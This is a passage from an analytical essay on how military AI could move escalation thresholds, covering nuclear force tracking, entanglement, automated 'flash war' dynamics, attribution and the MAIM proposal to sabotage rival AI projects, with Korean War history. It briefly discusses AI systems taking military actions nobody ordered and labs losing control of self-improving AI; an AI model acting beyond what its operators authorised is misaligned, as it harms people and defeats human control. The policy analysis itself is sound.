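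The technology doesn't have to work for this to happen. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) examined the problem for RAND. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND thought faster analysis and more sensor data could lead countries to believe their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable, and to take drastic steps in response. Johnson similarly argues that inadvertent escalation depends less on whether a disarming attack would succeed than on whether the other side thinks someone is preparing one.

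A defender can fear an attack that no sensible attacker would try. Suppose B has twenty nuclear launchers and A has the same chance of finding and destroying each, independently of the others. If that chance is 90%, A has only a 12% chance of destroying all twenty, and on average two survive. At 95%, the chance of destroying all twenty is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. A would have to track the launchers almost perfectly before a first strike looked safe. But B doesn't know whether A's figure is 90% or 99%, and better software might raise it from one to the other without any visible change in A's forces.

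The mechanism should therefore be strongest where a country's nuclear force is small, has few places to hide and faces a rival with many accurate conventional weapons. It also depends on beliefs about how fast the technology is improving. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes such beliefs central to its explanation of how much risk countries will take to add AI to their nuclear forces.

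AI may also help states hide their forces. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, has since argued that AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". Lonergan cites this as a reason to think nuclear deterrence may hold. Burdette and colleagues also list deception among the uses of AI they recommend to the US military. If launchers can hide behind convincing decoys and false signals, a disarming strike remains unlikely to succeed. But the same deception would make it harder for B to tell a survey flight from a targeting mission. Geist's argument therefore answers the fear that nuclear forces will become vulnerable better than the fear that their owners will misread what they see.

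### Entanglement and sudden jumps

Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share the systems that detect attacks and carry orders. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this a form of entanglement and argues that a state trying to win a conventional war could damage its enemy's nuclear command system without meaning to threaten it. He calls these "incidental attacks" in *For Better or for Worse* (2019).

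Early-warning satellites illustrate how such a threshold can move. A satellite that only watches for nuclear missiles is of no use to an army in a conventional war, so an enemy has little reason to attack it. Acton considers what would happen if the United States deployed conventional boost-glide weapons, which launch on a rocket and then glide to their targets at very high speed. Ground radars would mostly miss them, so Russia would almost inevitably use its early-warning satellites to watch for them, and China might do the same. Washington would then have a reason to disable the satellites, because they would be helping its enemy fight the conventional war. American commanders would see them as ordinary military targets, while Moscow would still see them as part of its nuclear warning system.

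Acton had set out three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear escalation in Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*:

- In crisis instability, leaders fear that they will lose their nuclear weapons unless they use them.
- In misinterpreted warning, they take the attack on their sensors as preparation for a nuclear strike.
- In the damage-limitation window, they worry that they are about to lose the ability to destroy some of the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can launch them.

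The third doesn't require a threat to anyone's second-strike capability. Acton added a preface to stress that American attempts to limit damage in this way would almost certainly fail against China or Russia. Leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how poor it was.

A military can also mistake nuclear weapons for conventional ones. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces hunting DF-26s that they believe are conventional and destroying nuclear ones.

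Acton traces this risk to better conventional weapons, dual-use systems, cuts in backup equipment and war plans that call for attacks on command networks, none of which depends on AI. But AI makes it more attractive to use the same systems for conventional and nuclear missions. Hersman describes sensors, fast networks and AI tools that give commanders a wider view of both conventional and nuclear threats. AI may also increase the number of cyber intrusions into these networks. Acton warns that the victim of cyber espionage against early-warning systems could mistake it for a destructive attack. An AI agent looking for conventional military data could enter a nuclear-related system without its operators intending it.

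Hersman goes further and argues that a crisis may skip most of the escalation ladder. The article compares a sudden passage from low-level hostility to strategic conflict to a wormhole, a shortcut through space. Suppose A spreads forged videos to turn B's public against its leaders. A considers this propaganda, far below armed conflict. B's leaders find that citizens and soldiers no longer trust their orders, and conclude that A is trying to disable the government before an attack. Neither side has sent ships or fired shots, so neither has had the warnings that earlier thresholds usually provide.

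Hersman's main case, the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, is less clear-cut. In February an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir killed 40 Indian paramilitaries. India bombed what it said was a terrorist camp in Pakistan, Pakistan sent aircraft across the line dividing Kashmir, and Pakistani forces shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot. False stories about the crisis reached more than 2.8 million Facebook users. India also claimed to have shot down a Pakistani F-16, although two American officials said that a count had found none missing. The disinformation increased tensions, but the dispute over the F-16 may have helped end the fighting, because each government could tell its public that it had won. Hersman accepts this possibility but calls such a victory "borrowed time". The crisis also passed through several recognisable steps, so it is a weak example of a sudden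 jump.

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the theory of entanglement more broadly. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma because leaders whose nuclear forces are in danger have other options, and starting a nuclear war with a stronger enemy would usually be worse than any of them. They add that a pre-emptive nuclear strike is hard to carry out. Kroenig and Massa examined the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and found no case in which using or threatening dual-capable systems led to nuclear escalation, although nuclear powers had done both for decades.

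Their criticism is persuasive about the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that has lost a radar is far more likely to protest, disperse its missiles or retaliate conventionally than to launch a nuclear weapon. But those responses can still be escalation that neither side wanted. Decades without nuclear use are also limited evidence about the war that Acton describes, because no two nuclear powers have fought a long conventional war in which they systematically attacked each other's warning satellites and command networks.

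### Rules that run faster than leaders

When a state automates a response, somebody has to decide in advance what will trigger it. Suppose B programs a shore battery to fire at any uncrewed vessel that comes within three miles and appears to be carrying a weapon. B now has an exact threshold, but A can't see it. B's leaders may not fully understand it either, since it depends on what the software classifies as a weapon. If engineers retrain the software on new images, it may start classifying A's survey equipment as a missile launcher, changing the threshold without any leader in B having decided to change it.

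Two automated systems can then trigger each other. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by over 9% in five minutes. Trading programs rapidly sold the same falling contracts back and forth. Each sale made sense for the program that made it, but together the sales drove prices down. Human investors then worsened the fall by selling too. The article suggests that military software built to win a battle may likewise escalate because that is the best move at the time, even if the result is a wider war.

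A human in charge may not be much of a safeguard. The article describes a hypothetical AI system that warns commanders of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and offers several ways to respond. The commanders have minutes to choose and no time to check the warning. They could formally make the decision while relying on the machine for everything that goes into it. CSET describes a related dilemma in which leaders use AI to reduce uncertainty but then face new uncertainty about when the AI will fail.

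Stock exchanges responded to the crash with circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading when a price moves too fast. *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty to build similar safeguards into military AI. The software would track the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use, and would scale back offensive action if these rose too quickly. The paper notes two difficulties. No one has the authority to halt all sides in a war at once, as an exchange can halt all trading. An aggressor could also use salami tactics, making gains while staying just below the trigger level.

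Speed also affects deterrence in ways that partly cancel out. Lonergan argues that a threat of rapid, automated punishment may be more credible because a rival can't easily prevent it. But deterrence also requires reassurance, meaning that a rival must believe it will be spared if it complies. If B's system can't be stopped once it starts responding, A gains nothing by turning its boat around.

The danger is greatest under a narrow set of conditions, when both sides automate their responses in the same place and nobody has planned a pause. Software can shorten a decision, but ships and armies still take time to move, so leaders will still have hours or days in many crises. The main exception is computer networks, where an attack and a counterattack can both happen before anyone has read the first alert. Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. Hersman notes that better warning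 has generally been thought to do this and to reduce the pressure to strike first.

### Acts that nobody may have ordered

If B's shore battery sinks A's boat, A has to work out who decided to fire. A human commander may have given the order. The software may have followed its rules, misidentified the boat or been hacked by someone working for another party. Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, raised this problem after an unnamed Chinese official described to him a scenario of unintended escalation involving a drone. In an interview carried by The Verge Today, Allen asked whether troops would take a machine's action as an automated response or a commander's decision, and how they would know. He thinks the risk will grow until countries agree on norms for autonomous systems in conflict.

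B may not be able to explain what happened even if it wants to. Lonergan notes that the engineers who build generative AI models often can't reconstruct why a model produced a particular output. The United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of an AI-enabled weapon means, so the other side may learn very little from an assurance that a human was in control.

This doubt could raise or lower A's threshold for responding. A may treat the sinking as a malfunction and ask for compensation, as it might after a collision at sea. Governments sometimes want an excuse not to fight, and a malfunction gives them one. But B can exploit this by ordering an attack and blaming the software. If A suspects that B has done so before, it will be less inclined to believe B when a malfunction is real.

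Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, describes a similar temptation in space. American satellites equipped with lasers, microwave weapons or jammers could interfere with Chinese satellites in ways that are reversible and hard to attribute. In a crisis, such interference could serve as a "probing attack" to see how the other side responds. It would be a poor way to learn where a threshold lies, because a victim that doesn't know who attacked it, or whether anyone did, can't send a clear signal back.

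*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* takes almost the opposite view of AI and deniability, arguing that autonomous systems and shorter decision times leave great powers less room to avoid escalation than they had during the Cold War. Great powers could then let an incident pass because a client state or militia had acted with some independence, and they had hours to restrain it. If a militia's drones run on software that a great power supplies and updates, the victim may hold the supplier responsible for each attack. The two views are compatible, because a state that can't tell who ordered an attack may blame whoever built the weapon.

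States already have this problem with human crews. AI would make it worse mainly where machines act often, their owners can't explain what they did, and the governments involved don't trust each other's explanations. AI might also help, since an automated system can keep a detailed record of what it detected and did, but the record would calm a crisis only if the owner shared it and the victim believed it.

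### What Chinese scholars expect

These mechanisms depend on what rivals fear, so the views of experts in China are evidence about those fears as well as about the technology. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that Chinese defence experts worry that AI will make military crises harder for Beijing to control and to benefit from. According to CSET, Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles and found many experts concerned about rapid and uncontrollable escalation, in some cases to nuclear war. An earlier CSET review found that Chinese experts expected AI to undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States.

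CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* found that many Chinese experts doubted whether AI was trustworthy enough for military use, and feared that it could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or attack friendly forces. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, on Fudan University's website, argues that American military AI could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes. The Jamestown Foundation reports that China has long feared that "non-nuclear strategic weapons" could threaten its nuclear forces, and that AI adds to the threat.

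Johnson found that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures for budgets and development. Overestimating American tracking could lower China's threshold for surveillance even if American capabilities stayed the same. American planners who know the real limits of their systems would struggle to notice the change.

States may also view the same cyberattack differently. In Johnson's account, Chinese analysts are acutely aware that cyberattacks could reach their nuclear command systems, and the United States has begun to take the threat more seriously. Russian strategists seem calmer, and regard information warfare as a continuation of peacetime politics. A Russian operator who judges an intrusion by Russian standards may therefore misjudge how China or the United States would see it.

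Academic articles are an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders would do. Some of these authors have a political reason to present American weapons as dangerous, and none of them sets China's thresholds. But their doubts about China's own AI are harder to dismiss as propaganda, because they are awkward for a military that hopes to rely on it.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Lonergan doubts that anyone can say how AI in general will affect deterrence. Following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Lonergan compares AI to electricity, a technology that makes other things work, and concludes that AI's effects will vary with the use, the rival and the situation. Autonomy and speed can strengthen a threat while weakening reassurance. Better information from AI about a rival's capabilities and intentions would help prevent misjudgements if the algorithms are reliable and the data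 aren't badly biased.

That last effect would weaken the second link in the argument about unnoticed thresholds. If A's analysts could use AI to detect that B had become more nervous about survey ships, A could keep its ships away. Such detection seems plausible where a change leaves traces, such as new patrols, new equipment or angrier official statements, but less plausible where B's leaders have not made up their minds. CSET advises using AI for narrow questions and leaving humans to interpret an adversary's intent, which suggests it has less confidence in AI on this point.

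In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, examined six hypotheses:

- AI could shift the balance of power and tempt the stronger state to attack.
- A state could attack to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
- AI could make aggression cheaper in lives and money.
- Economic and social upheaval could lead governments to seek a distraction abroad.
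- AI systems could take military actions that nobody intended.
- Decision-support systems could give leaders wrong or overly hawkish advice.

RAND researchers judged all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the damage from mistakes. These are good reasons to think that a government will often absorb an offence, but weaker reasons to think that thresholds will stay where they are or that rivals will notice when they move. RAND's conclusion is also only about major wars, so it is consistent with AI causing more shootings at sea or more alarming intrusions into military networks, even if leaders contain most of them.

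The evidence for the mechanisms has been thin as well. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticizes claims about AI and instability for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames designed more to give perspective than to evaluate strategy. This criticism applies to most of the work on all six mechanisms. Each mechanism is a plausible sequence of steps, but theory alone can't show how often real governments would take the last step.

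The mechanisms also act on different parts of the five-link argument, so a finding about one may say nothing about another.

| Mechanism | Likely direction | Link most affected |
|---|---|---|
| No crew at risk | Raises the owner's threshold for answering the loss of a machine, but makes both sides readier to use force | 1 (the threshold moves) and 3 (the rival acts in the gap) |
| Dependence on AI | Lowers the threshold for interference with data centres, sensors and links | 1 (the threshold moves) and 2 (the rival does not know) |
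| Tracking of nuclear forces | Lowers the threshold for surveillance that was once routine | 1 (the threshold moves) and 4 (the offended state sees intent) |
| Entanglement | Blurs the line between conventional and nuclear targets | 2 (the rival does not know) and 4 (the offended state sees intent) |
| Automated speed | Makes the threshold exact but hidden, and hard to revise in time | 2 (the rival does not know) and 5 (the offended state responds) |
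| Doubtful intent | Blurs the threshold, and may raise or lower it | 4 (the offended state sees intent) |

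## When developing AI is itself treated as a provocation

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Such a programme would consist of engineers, chips and data centres, and need not include any weapons. But another government might fear it as much as a missile base if it expected to be subjugated as a result. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who quote the recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race to AGI could lead to war by making states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it is shifting.

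### Why a rival's lead might seem intolerable

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), gives the best-known account of how states would respond. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Because every state expects this, all should be deterred from trying.

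A state watching its rival approach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, fears that the rival will lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. It also fears that a rival who keeps control might use the AI to develop weapons that nobody can counter, such as a way to find every missile submarine. The watching state therefore has a reason to act whether it thinks its rival is careless or competent.

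States might tolerate a rival's small lead in AI if it stayed small. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human pace. If this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would be equal to five years of ordinary progress.

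Nobody knows whether such a lead would let one state dominate the rest. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that states can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an attack that used superintelligence might leave dozens of an arsenal's warheads intact. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that a perceived threat is enough to tempt a rival into preventive action, even if dominance turns out to be impossible.

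Governments do not yet seem to be this afraid. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of strategic defeat. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that changes, private ownership of the leading American laboratories may not reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as an extension of American state power, even though a private company built it.

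### A ladder of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* includes an example of an escalation ladder for attacks on AI projects, with four named thresholds.

| Position on the ladder | What a state does there |
|---|---|
| Below all four thresholds | Spies on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Past the covert sabotage threshold | Steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), quietly degrades training or makes chips fail more often |
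| Past the overt sabotage threshold | Deletes code or launches cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants |
| Past the kinetic threshold | Physically attacks data centres or power plants |
| Past the threshold to broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens assets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists by default, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt, but that states must maintain it. They propose that rivals agree on the escalation ladder and make it common knowledge that they are ready to use it. Rivals should also build data centres far from cities and avoid burying or fortifying them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Inspections would help a state distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre running consumer services.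 States would also develop better cyberattacks to reduce their need for missiles.

Two parts of this plan conflict. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage. But they also want to ensure that no rival misreads sabotage, and an engineer who finds a faulty chip has no reason to think another government damaged it as a warning.

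In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone identifying the saboteur, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. That is a good answer about deterrence. However, they also say that if other communication fails, a state can use early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. The signal succeeds only if the rival discovers the sabotage and works out what provoked it.

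### What a rival can observe

The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test because aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive material from the explosion. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it. Iskander Rehman recounts this in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* and expects no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence.

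A foreign government can photograph data centres and count chip shipments, but these don't show what researchers have discovered. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It surprised senior American officials partly because better algorithms had allowed DeepSeek to spend much less than its American competitors. A government could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, Washington might conclude that it was racing to superintelligence.

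Developers themselves have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that they have not been able to predict how good it will be at finding software flaws. They can also considerably extend a model's abilities after training, so even an accurate inspection may soon be out of date.

Even fairly good intelligence may produce mostly false alarms, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has started a recursion. Suppose also that analysts detect a real recursion 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. About two alarms in three would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would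 usually attack a project that had not started a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections, backed by the threat of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular because a state would need the threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections it couldn't see breaches and so couldn't convincingly threaten to punish them. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that states would be afraid anyway, but a policy of early sabotage gives states less time to find out whether their fear is justified.

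Delaney is more optimistic about what China could see, because security at American laboratories is weak and a recursion would probably take long enough for China to notice. This leads to the odd recommendation, for anyone who favours MAIM, that American companies should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because better protection against thieves would also leave a worried rival with less information.

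### A line across gradual progress

AI improves gradually, so its development has no threshold as clear as the use of a nuclear weapon. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask what level of American progress China would refuse to accept, and conclude that the United States could get around any limit with salami tactics, advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

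Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation with full autonomy. By Schelling's standard this is a better choice than a general limit on capability, because "fully autonomous" at least sounds like a difference in kind. But laboratories may approach full autonomy so gradually that nobody can tell when they reach it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the large role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of recursion. A laboratory could also stay within the limit by having a few engineers approve occasional decisions, and still gain nearly all the speed of full autonomy.

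The line may also come too late. MIRI cites the view that a recursion could outrun attempts to identify and stop it, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years for this. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

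Hendrycks and Khoja's other answer is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Although they have never said exactly how destructive, no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. But a rival gives up little by staying well away from the grid, whereas staying well below an unstated limit on AI would mean giving up progress it wants for its economy and armed forces. A vague limit on AI is therefore less likely to make rivals keep a safe margin.

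Gradual progress may also make an attack seem less urgent. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. On this view, a state can't find an obvious point at which to attack partly because none exists. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed otherwise might still act rashly.

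### Deterrence without a second strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, D is the damage if the attempt fails and I is the initial cost of acting. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. A prize of about 12 is enough to justify the strike if π is 90%, but the prize has to be worth 910 if π is 10%. A secure second-strike capability keeps π low, so waiting is safer than attacking.

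In the paper's model of an AGI race, the state that comes second ends up with almost nothing and can't retaliate. It also suffers the full disaster if the leader loses control of its AI. A state can therefore no longer count on surviving if it waits. But this result depends on the assumption that the first state to reach AGI dominates every domain. In reality, a state that had fallen behind in AI might still have working nuclear missiles.

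Mazarr objects that MAIM depends on early attacks succeeding, whereas stability in the Cold War came from both sides knowing that a first strike would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. An article in AI Frontiers describes how two states with such a policy might panic. If state A thinks that state B is about to attack its AI project, and that the attack would make A lose the race, A has a reason to attack first.

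Sabotage might also provoke the retaliation that MAIM leaves out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before attacking an American data centre. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues under which rivals would deter attacks on essential AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate. This would protect the AI projects that MAIM needs to remain open to attack.

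*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, published in 2025 by RAND's Rehman, Mazarr and Karl Mueller, was an early critique of MAIM. In Mazarr's summary, the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The three feared that attempting MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MIRI adds that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can return to a saved version of their model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

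Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it makes racing less worthwhile and may push a rival towards safer methods. Delaney estimated a chance of about 25% that MAIM will delay AI development by at least six months. This figure is the product of a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power, a 60% chance that it then carries out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show where the argument could fail. China may be afraid but not attack, or it may attack without making the United States back down.

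### Norms that have not formed

A record of restraint strengthened the nuclear firebreak, but governments have no such record with AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments see training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as far outside acceptable conduct, while MAIM requires them to see some training runs as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

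If they are right, the most dangerous period may come after one government has changed its mind but before the other has noticed. A laboratory could start a larger version of last year's training run and cross a threshold that did not exist a year earlier, much as State A's survey ship did at the disputed island.

The leading alternatives to MAIM could cause a similar misunderstanding. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr combines resilience with a promise not to attack the other side's AI projects, and suggests hiding, dispersing and fortifying AI facilities. But Hendrycks and Khoja would see hostile intent in a rival that fortified its projects and refused to negotiate. If Washington followed Mazarr's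 advice while Beijing accepted the logic of MAIM, an American company that buried a data centre to discourage an attack could make one more likely.

Reassurance might prevent this, but Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. Today's promises may not bind the United States after AI has made it far more powerful, and its leaders' intentions may change once dominance is within reach. They think partial reassurance may still be enough, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that the United States can achieve dominance or would use it to destroy other governments.

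### Acts with no agreed place on the ladder

States already interfere with each other's AI development by means short of attacking data centres. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss export controls as a way to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, and compare them to limits on uranium. MIRI asks why states do not yet use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, and mentions export controls as an existing exception. Delaney groups export controls with sanctions and proxy wars as indirect forms of pressure.

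The controls may also affect how threatened China feels. It has less computing power than the United States, and Delaney suggests this might keep it from competing even if it had the same models.

China contested American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, which is how a government handles a trade dispute. It might respond differently to the same controls if it came to believe that its survival would depend on computing power.

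Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a standard technique in AI engineering, but American developers such as OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of using it to copy their models. Governments might therefore disagree about whether it is ordinary engineering or a threat to one country's lead in AI.

Stealing a model's weights narrows the gap more directly. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM said this is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it reduces one state's advantage over another. But it might also make the state that steals the weights less afraid of falling behind. If the United States stopped both theft and distillation, it would protect its lead but might give China a stronger motive for sabotage.

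Rehman notes that the United States and China have both run extensive cyber-espionage campaigns to steal AI data and intellectual property, and warns that hacking a company or poisoning its data in peacetime could be a serious provocation. The United States has no declared policy putting particular private AI companies off limits. Its 2018 nuclear posture review suggests that the country might respond very forcefully to a devastating cyberattack, but gives little indication of how it would respond to covert sabotage of a training run.

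### A covert sabotage, link by link

Suppose State B is ahead in AI, and its leading company trains models in a large data centre. State A has spied on the company for years, and B has only complained. A now plants code that makes the chips fail slightly more often. A's leaders think they have moved one step beyond spying and are still far below the threshold for war.

B's threshold has already moved because its armed forces have begun running air-defence software in the same building. A doesn't know this, since the contract is secret and the site looks commercial. The code therefore disrupts the air defences as well as the training. B's engineers blame faulty hardware for months, then find the code during a dispute over the island. B's leaders conclude that A sabotaged their air defences to prepare for an attack, and must decide whether to respond with force.

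The first two links are plausible wherever a company serves both civilian and military customers. A is also strongly tempted to act, because covert sabotage looks inexpensive and easy to deny. The fourth link depends on B discovering the code. If B never finds it, B loses computing time and has nobody to blame. If B finds the code but can't identify the culprit, A may escape punishment or B may blame another country. An attacker who expects to stay hidden also has less reason to hold back.

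The last link is the least certain. In the small number of tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both continued at a slower pace. B might also tolerate losing a few weeks' training, but less easily if it believed its air defences were under attack. B could have reduced the risk by keeping the military software elsewhere. It could also have declared the data centre off limits, as Rehman suggests the United States may need to do for some private laboratories, although this would have revealed to A which building mattered most.

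## Historical cases of new weapons and misjudged thresholds

Most claims about AI and escalation thresholds are predictions, but earlier crises and earlier technologies offer a partial test of the five-link argument.

### China's entry into the Korean War

The standard example of inadvertent escalation is China's entry into the Korean War in autumn 1950. North Korea had invaded the South in June. A United Nations force, mostly American and commanded by General Douglas MacArthur, drove the invaders back and prepared to cross the 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas. According to RAND, officials raised the possibility that this would bring China into the war, but dismissed it. China did enter the war, and the fighting went on for more than two years.

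Early on 3 October, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, to give a warning. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950) records Zhou saying that if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, China would not sit by but would *guan*, a verb that can mean anything from taking an interest in a matter to taking charge of it. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while India would need eighteen to act on his telegram. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business.

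China's warning became more definite as it was relayed to Washington. A State Department telegram of 5 October, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), reported that China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Korean forces did.

Many American officials didn't believe the warning. The ambassador in Moscow, Kirk (1950), had already cabled that China was probably bluffing, though he advised prudence. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, also said China was probably bluffing, and that it was too late to stop the advance. Officials distrusted Panikkar as a messenger. They also reasoned that China's best time to intervene had been the summer, when UN forces held only a small corner of the peninsula. In early September they had noticed Chinese troops gathering near the border, and when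 those troops stayed there, officials grew more confident that they would never cross it. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007) found that many officials kept their first view until it was clear that China had entered the war.

Washington would have struggled to locate China's threshold for entering the Korean War even with better intelligence, because Beijing changed its mind three times in less than two weeks. Donggil Kim, a historian at Peking University, reconstructed the decision from Russian and Chinese archives in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2016).

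| October 1950 | Beijing's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Refuses Stalin's request for troops | Most of the party's secretariat is opposed |
| 5 | Agrees, if the Soviet Union helps | UN forces are about to cross, and Stalin is pressing |
| 12 | Refuses again | Stalin can't provide air cover for at least two months |
| 13 | Agrees without air cover | Leaders expect UN forces to halt near Pyongyang |

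The last decision rested on a misjudgement of American intentions. Peng Dehuai, who was to command the Chinese troops, argued that if they took up positions in the northern mountains, the UN advance would stop between Pyongyang and Wonsan. China could then hold the north without fighting and spend six months training with Soviet weapons. Peng had some grounds for this, because MacArthur had ordered his non-Korean troops to stay well south of the border, and Britain had assured Beijing through India that only Koreans would be stationed near it. Kim finds it ironic that steps meant to keep China out made intervention seem low-risk. MacArthur relaxed the limit on 17 October, but Chinese troops still crossed the Yalu River two days later. Korean War Online's *Korean Service* puts their number at about 80,000 by 1 November, and neither MacArthur nor Washington had known they were coming.

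Historians still disagree about where China's threshold for entering the Korean War lay. They long placed it at the Yalu, but later work placed it at the 38th parallel, the view RAND reports. Kim (2016), in *New insights into Mao’s initial strategic consideration towards the Korean War intervention*, doubts that the parallel was decisive, because Mao had wanted to send troops in the summer, before any American troops crossed it. In Kim's account, Mao cared more about protecting a new and shaky regime and about whether China could win.

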